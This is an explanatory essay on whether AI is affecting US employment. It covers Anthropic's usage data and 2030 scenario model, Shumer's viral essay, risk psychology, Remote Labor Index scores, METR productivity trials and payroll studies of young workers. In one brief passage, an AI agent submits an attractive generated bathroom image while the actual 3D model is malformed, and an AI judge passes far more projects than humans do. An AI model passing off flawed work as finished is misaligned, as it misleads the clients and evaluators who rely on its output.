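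Records of how people use AI can correct estimates of what it could do in theory. For example, researchers had rated authorizing drug refills at a pharmacy as fully exposed to AI, but Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory's March 2026 labor market study, which used the Index data, reported that Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The records come from one company's customers, though, and Anthropic says they give only a partial picture. Labor statistics are also needed to show whether anyone lost a job after handing a task to Claude.

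McCrory used those statistics in his July 2026 essay, *Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?* By then about 20 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, yet new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed low for four years, according to The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026). Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. People were also not changing occupations faster than before, according to Peregian Digital Hub's summary, *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

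McCrory's explanation is that AI so far multiplies what skilled people can do. People who know more about their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. People who have used Claude for six months also get better results than newcomers, and McCrory argues that experience wouldn't matter if AI were good enough on its own. Some of the gap between experienced users and newcomers may exist because people who did badly gave up before six months. McCrory's argument is also based on the models of early 2026, and better models may need less skill from their users.

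He added two qualifications. Hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had weakened, though he found it hard to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work. According to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, he also told a Harvard forum in September that large companies have to reorganize their data before AI helps them much, so the costs come before the gains. If he is right about the delay, today's low unemployment is weaker evidence about 2029 than it seems.

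The essay came out a month after Amodei returned to warning of lasting job losses. Most of what he and McCrory say is compatible, though Lichtenberg described the two as in sharp tension. Amodei had already agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, and McCrory's expectation of no noticeable rise in unemployment covers only the year to July 2027. They do differ over what kind of technology AI is. Amodei calls it a general substitute for human labor, while in McCrory's data it mainly complements skilled people. Not all readers treated the essay as neutral measurement. The technology commentator Robert Scoble welcomed it as Anthropic "doing marketing that isn't full of fear".

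### From five assumptions to an unemployment rate

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model of the US economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone choose the assumptions and see the result. McCrory is a co-author, and Korinek now works for Anthropic.

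The model divides workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, about 62 percent of the total, have jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. AI affects only their tasks, and everyone else feels its effects indirectly. A user of the public tool sets five inputs:

- **Capability:** the share of all work tasks that AI can affect.
- **Adoption:** how much of that work people actually use AI for.
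- **Autonomy:** how much of the AI-assisted work AI does without a person.
- **Productivity:** how much more output AI gives on each task.
- **Adjustment:** how long a displaced worker takes to find a job in a new occupation. The normal figure is about three months.

The economists chose three sets of values for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs* | | | |
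| Capability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Autonomy | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Adjustment (approximate months) | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| *Results* | | | |
| Economic output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
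| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios also differ in how many new tasks AI creates for people. It creates one new task for every two it automates in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial scenario, and none in the extreme scenario.

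The substantial scenario can be illustrated with an economy of 1,000 workers, each doing one unit of work. AI can affect 300 units, and people use it for 40 percent of them, or 120. It does three quarters of those, 90 units, by itself. About 22 units of new work appear for people, leaving a net loss of about 68. People do the other 30 units with AI's help, which reduces the labor per unit by 36 percent. Because this work is cheaper, customers buy about 25 percent more of it, so AI's help frees only about 6 more workers. In total, AI frees the labor of about 74 people.

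Most of them don't have to leave knowledge work. The economy is richer and buys more of everything, including the knowledge work that AI has not taken over, and that work employs about 44 of the 74. The other 30 or so need to move to jobs that AI doesn't affect, such as electrician or builder. The full simulation counts from mid-2026 and lets knowledge workers' relative pay fall, which saves some of their jobs. By 2030 about 25 people in every 1,000 have had to leave knowledge work. Eighteen of them have found jobs outside it, and seven are still looking. Those seven account for nearly all of the rise in unemployment from a normal 3.8 percent to 4.6 percent.

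The effect on pay depends on how much AI raises productivity and who receives the gain. Overall productivity rises by roughly the product of labor's share of income, the share of work done with AI, and the gain on each task. In the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of a 57 percent gain. Investors receive part of the gain because machines and data centers are in short supply. The average wage is 2.1 percent higher than it would be without AI, and nearly all of the increase goes to workers outside knowledge work, because employers compete for them.

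Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches the 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Amodei warned of. In that scenario, workers' total earnings are almost the same as they would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the income knowledge workers lose would cost around 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

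The extreme results also depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts, even if the AI is the same. If knowledge workers' pay could fall at once to whatever employers would offer, only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If their pay hardly adjusted, 24 percent would be unemployed.

### What outside economists object to

Anthropic showed a draft to economists including Acemoglu and published the criticisms it had not resolved. Some of these economists doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model almost always predicts that they will, because it assumes that a 1 percent fall in the cost of a task raises purchases of it by only 0.5 percent. Bessen's explanation for the growth in software jobs requires demand to respond much more strongly. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of this response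 range from below 1 percent to above 1 percent. With a higher figure, AI that assists people could add knowledge jobs, though full automation would still remove some.

The model also represents workers crudely. Everyone within a group earns the same, and a displaced worker who changes groups immediately earns the new group's full wage, although in the past displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. Since the model has no young or junior workers, it can't represent Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs or the weak hiring that worries McCrory. It also counts all healthcare professionals, including nurses, as knowledge workers, while Anthropic's public page lists nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into.

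The model's omissions may make its extreme scenario too mild. It leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which can cause further job losses, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. It also leaves out capable robots, which could compete for the manual jobs that absorb displaced office workers in the model. In the extreme scenario, those manual workers earn a third more than they would without AI, which seems the least reliable of the model's results.

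Other critics think the extreme scenario is too dramatic. In an essay that Nolan describes, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed the prospect of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll argues that such growth would require, among other things, automation that spreads far faster than ever before and enough demand to absorb all the new output. He thinks AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Some reviewers also called the extreme case more of a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest case already understated the evidence.

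These disagreements are productive because each critic can point to a specific assumption and in some cases change it and rerun the model, which nobody can do with the statement that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

### The public's assumptions

Most polls don't ask how large a change people expect. Anthropic's economists tried to find out by asking people about the model's inputs. The polling firm Morning Consult put the five questions to 10,980 US adults on August 11–23, 2026, and the economists calculated the 2030 economy that the answers implied.

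The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. They thought AI would work alone about half the time and cut the time a suitable task takes by a third. They expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. With these answers as inputs, the model gives a median unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario, and output 8.6 percent higher than without AI.

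The survey never asked Americans about unemployment, so it would be wrong to say they expect a rate of 4.6 percent. The economists also used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey left out, which pulls the results towards that scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, presumably those with firmer views about AI. The spread of answers is probably more informative than the median. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it would cut the time at least in half.

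### Policies that wait for a number

A government can decide in advance what it would do in each scenario, even if it doesn't know which one is coming. The Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June applies this idea by tying its proposals for the US to the unemployment rate.

At about 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, training grants linked to particular employers, tax credits for firms that retrain workers for different roles, and investment accounts that would eventually cover every working-age adult. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and support people whose benefits have run out. It would also back rules to slow displacement, which would have to apply to all firms because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would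 need to replace incomes for a large part of the workforce, perhaps funded by new taxes on AI use. Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

The US already does something like this. Since 1970 a federal program has lengthened unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high, although its triggers can take effect late and unevenly. Congress could fix those triggers now without settling whether Amodei is right.

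The unemployment rate is a natural trigger because governments publish it regularly and most people understand it, but it can miss a large fall in pay. In the run of the extreme scenario where pay adjusts immediately, knowledge workers earn 42 percent less, yet overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent and would never trigger the stronger measures. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor's share of income, but gives no thresholds for them.

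A threshold also doesn't account for the cause of job losses. The Argument points out that monthly jobs figures show what happened but not why. This matters little for unemployment benefits, since someone laid off in a banking crisis needs the money just as much, but it matters a lot for rules that slow down AI, which would do nothing to end the crisis.

One of the proposals, the investment accounts, can't wait for a threshold. Anthropic says the accounts must start before disruption is visible, because savings need years to grow. Spending public money on them now instead of on something else requires some judgment about how likely the disruption is.

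### Late data and missing probabilities

Measurements describe the past, and AI changes quickly. The September 2026 model starts from records of Claude use from late 2025. The unemployment rate shows AI's effects even later. It differs by only 0.7 percentage points between the modest and substantial scenarios in 2030, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. For years, ordinary fluctuations in the rate could hide which path the economy is on.

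Korinek's answer is to watch the inputs to the scenarios. He told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities improve, how fast AI spreads and how much it raises productivity (Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*). For example, if by 2028 people were using AI for a quarter of the work it can affect, adoption would have passed the modest scenario's level for 2030, whatever the unemployment rate. Being able to check a scenario without relying on the unemployment rate is an advantage of the approach, though nobody measures that share of work directly. The economists set today's figure at 10 percent by judgment, after noting that surveys of firms overstate it.

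The more serious objection is that scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". The modest scenario will look good if unemployment in 2030 is 4 percent, and the extreme one will if it is 12 percent. Readers may also assume the middle scenario is the most likely, although nothing in the model makes it so.

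McCrory replies that the scenarios are meant for planning. He told Axios that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize", and a single probability could make an outcome seem fixed when it partly depends on what governments and firms do. Scenarios do help with planning. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the...* (2026) that AI will get very good but spread slowly. Someone who agrees can combine the extreme scenario's capability with the modest scenario's adoption. AI would then do 10 percent of all work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario.

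But planners also have to choose how much to spend. Suppose that modernizing the unemployment system cost $10 billion and saved $100 billion in the extreme scenario but nothing in the others. It would be worth doing if the extreme scenario had more than a 10 percent chance of happening. The model can help estimate the savings, but not the probability of that scenario. Anthropic's economists could publish a rough range of probabilities, perhaps one for each of several policies, and still keep the assumptions open to inspection.

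They do sometimes make predictions, as McCrory did in July about the coming year. At the end of the Harvard forum, his host, the economist Jason Furman, asked him to come back and say "which of your forecasts were wrong", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI Toward...* (2026). McCrory will be able to say whether his July forecast was wrong, but he won't be able to do the same for the three scenarios unless his team says how likely it thinks each one is.

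## Does using the tools show something that forecasts and statistics miss?

Economists look for AI's effects on work in usage records, payrolls and economic models, while many technologists rely on their experience of using AI for their own work. That experience is good evidence of what AI can do, and it can be available months before the statistics. It is far weaker evidence of how much AI speeds people up, and weaker still of whether anyone will lose a job.

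### Shumer's essay

The most widely read account of this kind is an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing assistant company OthersideAI, posted on X on February 10, 2026. Two days later, X's counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026).

Shumer (2026), in the Fortune version of *Something big is happening in AI*, thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase that the coronavirus was in in February 2020, when few people took it seriously and the world was about three weeks from changing. His evidence is his own job. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished work that needs no corrections. The AI has also opened the app, clicked through it and revised what didn't work well. A couple of months earlier, he was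 still guiding it and making edits. Now, he writes, he is "no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job".

Shumer (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, then tells everyone else to expect the same in law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing and customer service, perhaps within one to five years. Like Amodei, he thinks AI is a general substitute for mental work, so displaced workers will have no obvious field to retrain for. He thinks people who find AI unimpressive have mostly tried old or free versions. The essay's longer version also cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete alone. Shumer says that length doubles roughly every four to seven months.

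Most of the replies accepted that AI had improved but rejected what Shumer inferred from it. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the evidence was almost entirely personal. He also thought the comparison with the pandemic was wrong, because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while AI has to get through purchasing decisions, regulation, liability rules and the inertia of large organizations.

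Pavón's objection is a strong argument against the claim that job losses will come quickly, but it doesn't address the claim about ability. Shumer partly concedes that institutions will slow AI down, since he advises people to lean towards regulated work and roles where someone has to take legal responsibility, which he thinks will "buy time".

Shumer also still has his job running his company, although AI took over the tasks he used to do. He had seen automation for himself, but he was predicting displacement without having seen it.

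### Reading about a risk and meeting it

Psychologists have studied why people who read about a risk and people who live with it can reach different decisions. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the odds. The other half faced the same odds but saw only two unlabeled buttons. Each click drew one outcome, and they could click as often as they liked until they felt ready to choose one button for real money.

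| Gamble with a rare, large outcome | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 points for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points | 25% chance of winning 3 points | 64% | 12% |

People who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight in their choices, and people who learned them by clicking buttons gave rare outcomes too little. Small samples explain much of this difference, which is called the description–experience gap. The typical participant clicked each button about seven times. If a button has a one-in-ten chance of a loss, someone who clicks it seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss.

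Workers who have used AI for a year and kept their jobs resemble students who have not yet drawn the loss. That fits the polls, in which far more people expect AI to cut jobs in general than fear for their own. But the odds behind each button stayed the same throughout the experiment, while the risk to a job may rise with every new model. A safe year with last year's AI may therefore be an even worse guide to future risk than seven clicks were to the odds. The experiment also covered only events with a probability of 20 percent or less. US workers surveyed by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues put their chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average, so the finding may not hold for workers who think their risk is higher.

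Fear also depends on more than the odds. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews research from several branches of psychology and proposes that people facing a danger judge how likely and how bad it is, but also feel something, such as dread, at the moment of deciding. Feelings respond to how immediate and vivid a danger is, even when the odds stay the same. Feeling and judgment can conflict, as when someone is terrified of flying and relaxed in a car while knowing that the car is more dangerous, and people then often act on the feeling.

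For most readers, watching AI finish a day's work in ten minutes is more immediate than a forecast of 20 percent unemployment, and it could frighten a person whose estimate of the odds had not changed. If so, a technologist's alarm is partly a reaction to the demonstration, and its strength isn't extra evidence about the labor market. However, the authors proposed their hypothesis to explain existing findings, and nobody in the review was facing automation.

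Elke Weber, who worked on both papers, applied these ideas to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that worry leads people to take precautions, and that living through harm produces worry more reliably than statistics do. Few people at the time had noticed any harm from global warming, so few were alarmed. Climate scientists were alarmed partly because some had watched the changes in the Arctic and the Pacific Islands, and partly because their training made them trust models. She expected that personal experience would eventually persuade everyone else, perhaps too late to act.

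AI company staff resemble the scientists in this account, since they use the strongest models before anyone else. But Weber also points out that familiarity tends to make a hazard seem less dangerous, and that technical experts rate nuclear power as much safer than the public does. The AI experts Pew surveyed were also less pessimistic about jobs than the public. Being close to a technology can therefore make people more or less alarmed, and either reaction could be mistaken.

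Weber explains that people who learn from experience give extra weight to recent events, so they underrate a rare event most of the time and overrate it just after it occurs. A software developer who saw AI succeed at something hard last Monday may therefore overrate how likely such successes are. The comparison with climate is also limited because unemployment is easier to imagine. Most adults know somebody who has lost a job, while few in 2006 knew anybody who had lost a home to rising seas.

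People's optimism about their own prospects may widen the gap between their fears for the country and their fears for themselves. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 life events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Kruger and Burrus later found that people are optimistic in this way about rare bad events but pessimistic about common ones, because they focus on their own chances and neglect everyone else's. If the same is true of jobs, workers will underestimate their relative risk while AI layoffs are rare and overestimate it if layoffs become widespread.

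Some of this optimism may not be a mistake. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) shows that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. A risk concentrated in a few people has a similar effect. Suppose 5 workers in 100 have a 90 percent chance of losing their job to AI and the other 95 have a 1 percent chance. The average risk is about 5.5 percent, so 95 of the 100 would be right to say theirs is below average. Job losses from AI could easily be this concentrated.

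### Why fast growth is hard to judge

Shumer chose the pandemic as his comparison because most people saw it coming too late. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) studied that mistake as it happened, in three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

Participants in the first experiment guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because they imagined the number climbing in a nearly straight line. On average they underestimated its growth by 46 percent. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that many people make this error and that cases were doubling every three days. Those participants guessed more accurately and supported social distancing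 more.

All participants in the third experiment learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Fifteen days is five doublings, which multiplies the starting number by 32. The researchers had half the participants first make four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173 percent higher than those of people who went straight to the answer, and they were more supportive of lockdown measures. Knowing the doubling time was evidently not enough, and working through the steps improved people's estimates. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, researchers in Germany also raised support for pandemic rules by teaching people about exponential growth.

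*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who had already completed them for pay. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

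| When | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| About six months later | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle two scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Over 13 months the score rose 16.5-fold, which means it doubled about every 3.2 months. At that pace it would reach 83 percent in February 2027 and 165 percent in May, which is impossible because an agent can't pass more than 100 percent of the projects.

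Any percentage that grows exponentially has to slow down as it nears 100. One way to allow for this is to track the odds, the number of projects passed for each one failed, which have no upper limit. The odds rose from 1 in 39 to about 0.7, doubling every 2.7 months. If they kept doubling at that rate, the score would be about 60 percent in February 2027, 76 percent in May and 94 percent in November. That would still be very fast, but it isn't guaranteed. The remaining projects may be the hardest, and some may need abilities that improve more slowly.

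Part of the rise also came from better test conditions. By July the testers were giving each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticize its work before submission. These changes make the test closer to how people use AI, but the October and November scores therefore reflect more than differences between models.

In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the score had "barely moved" from 2.5 percent, since the best agents were still below 5 percent. Extending the first six months in a straight line would have predicted a score of about 6 percent by November, and extending the same two points as an exponential curve would have predicted only about 8 percent. The two scores came from six and then ten passes out of 240, which are too few to reveal a growth rate.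 Participants in Lammers' third experiment had a reliable doubling time to work from, but nobody has one for AI.

Someone using the tools every day in early 2026 might have noticed the change before it appeared in the index. Shumer wrote that "something clicked" that year, and the index's big jump came five months after his essay. He had used the tools mainly for programming, which makes up little of the index, so he may have been partly lucky. But he also predicted that other kinds of work would follow, and the index's results on ability have since moved in that direction.

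### Do people know how much AI helps them?

Technologists often describe what they notice when using AI as a speedup, such as "twice as fast", but they are bad at measuring it. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software, which anyone can read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers believed it had made them 20 percent faster (Dubach, 2026).

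The 19 percent slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, and METR thinks software developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026. It started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original participants and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning participants took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both results were uncertain enough to be compatible with a small slowdown.

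METR considers these new figures unreliable because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Many software developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The true gains were therefore likely larger than the trial measured.

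Participants seemed to know where AI would help, even though they were poor judges of how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that AI cut the time by about 12 percent on tasks where participants had expected it to help substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

A later METR survey suggests one reason why people overestimate the gain. METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers how AI had changed their work in March 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would not have been worth the time without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in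 an hour instead of three days, but if the chart hardly matters, the researcher's work is worth little more than before.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed, in answer to two or more of METR's questions, that their work was at least ten times as valuable with the tools. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

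Better evidence is starting to come from the work engineers produce. Epoch AI, a research group, examined changes that engineers made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of their working days, the engineers produced changes that would have taken an experienced software developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, but the estimates do not depend on how productive the engineers felt.

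These findings weaken claims about speed more than they weaken Shumer's main claim. To say how much faster AI makes you, you have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Shumer described something easier to judge, whether the app worked when he opened it, and a person can be right about that while being badly wrong about the hours saved.

People can also misjudge the quality of AI work, especially when they can't test it. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D file to inspect it. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed only 6.3 percent. A client in a hurry might also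 accept flawed work.

### From programming to other work

The case for Shumer's warning depends heavily on extending what he saw in programming to law and medicine, which he does in a single paragraph. Programming suits AI unusually well because an AI agent can run a program, see whether it works and try again, as it did with Shumer's apps. A contract can't be tested this way, and a bad clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programmers also face few regulatory barriers.

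In October 2025, generalizing from programming to other work would have been a mistake. AI was already writing much of the code at some companies, yet it failed nearly all the freelance projects in the index. It did best at sound editing, logos, report writing and code for interactive charts. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By November 2026, the best agent was passing two in five projects. AI's ability has spread well beyond programming, as Shumer expected, but it took months longer, a delay he could not have learned about from his own work.

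One of his supporting arguments has held up less well. The METR measurements he cited rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This works for programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails across freelance work, where success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. AI could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A rule such as "AI can now do day-long tasks" would lead an illustrator to underestimate AI and a music transcriber to overestimate it.

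The index also leaves out much of what people get paid for. It excludes work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as managing a project. The freelancers who had already done the projects supplied briefs and files that together contain enough information to finish the job. In ordinary work, finding out what the client wants is part of the job, and clients often change their minds when they see a draft. A score of 41 percent therefore means that AI can do two in five carefully specified projects, which is much less than it would need to do to replace two in five freelancers.

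The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while the median project had cost $200 when a person did it. An employer would save little on a median project that used the whole budget, but far more on a $10,000 project. Prices for a given level of AI ability also tend to fall.

Shumer's best example from outside programming is the managing partner of a large law firm, who told him that using AI was like having a team of associates available instantly. The partner is well placed to judge whether AI can do an associate's research, but that judgment doesn't settle how many associates the firm will hire. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, raises the same issue about the rising index scores when it compares the growth in what AI can do with the growth in what people remain comparatively good at. The partner's experience with the software shows only the growth in what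 AI can do.

Software developers had used these tools more than anyone, yet according to Bessen, the US had a record number of developers in February 2026, the month of Shumer's essay. Shumer might answer that job losses lag behind AI's abilities, and he did write that the effects would "ripple through the economy". He may be right, but his own experience can't establish it, because watching AI do a task doesn't show what an employer will then decide about hiring.

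Anyone can test what AI can do in their own field by giving the best available model a task they know well and checking the result as strictly as they would check a new colleague's. A few afternoons of this would probably teach a skeptical accountant more about AI's ability than any forecast would. Finding out what happens to accountants' jobs still requires employment data.

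## Are job losses visible in the data yet?

US employment data show no mass displacement of workers by AI as of November 2026. However, payroll records show that employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI is probably one of the reasons, but how much it has contributed is uncertain. Several hundred thousand people could lose work to AI without a visible rise in the unemployment rate.

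### The economy in late 2026

Few Americans are losing jobs, but finding one has become hard. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, but payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Rodgers and Kassens, who studied young workers for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, according to Higher Ed Dive. Low hiring is hardest on people looking for a first job, whatever effect AI has. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes young graduates' troubles to the low hiring rate and finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries.

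The weakness is clearest in office work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers estimated that there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, compared with the actual 31.9 million.

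The researchers say the 1.5 million missing workers are mostly people who were not hired, rather than people who lost jobs. They also say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, but the fall of 700,000 does not.

### Payroll records and young workers

The best-known evidence for an effect of AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a payroll study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, and follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do at least twice as fast, and divide them into five groups.

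From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 16 percent, which was calculated differently, adjusting for changes at each firm.

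By contrast, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent.

Almost all of the young workers' shortfall came from reduced hiring. Like other young people, those in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, but employers replaced fewer of those who left. Base pay hardly changed. California may be an exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims there that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

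They also used the Anthropic Economic Index to sort occupations by how people use Claude in them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but not in those where augmentation was common. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would affect the two groups differently. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

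### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs could have caused the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before the adjustment, and by 17.8 points after it. Many of the most rate-sensitive jobs are in construction, which has little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs.

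*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau paper, used records that match employers to their workers and estimated that up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025 may be due to monetary policy. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) had already argued that interest rates are a poor explanation for a decline concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

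Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, which could look like an effect of AI. But the results barely change when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and they shrink only slightly when they leave out technology firms. More generally, employment in exposed jobs boomed in 2020 relative to other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the relative employment of the most exposed young workers rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, which leaves 17 points to explain.

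A 2022 tax change stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money. That change can't explain the decline in customer service and other work outside technology, and the gap kept growing after Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in 2025.

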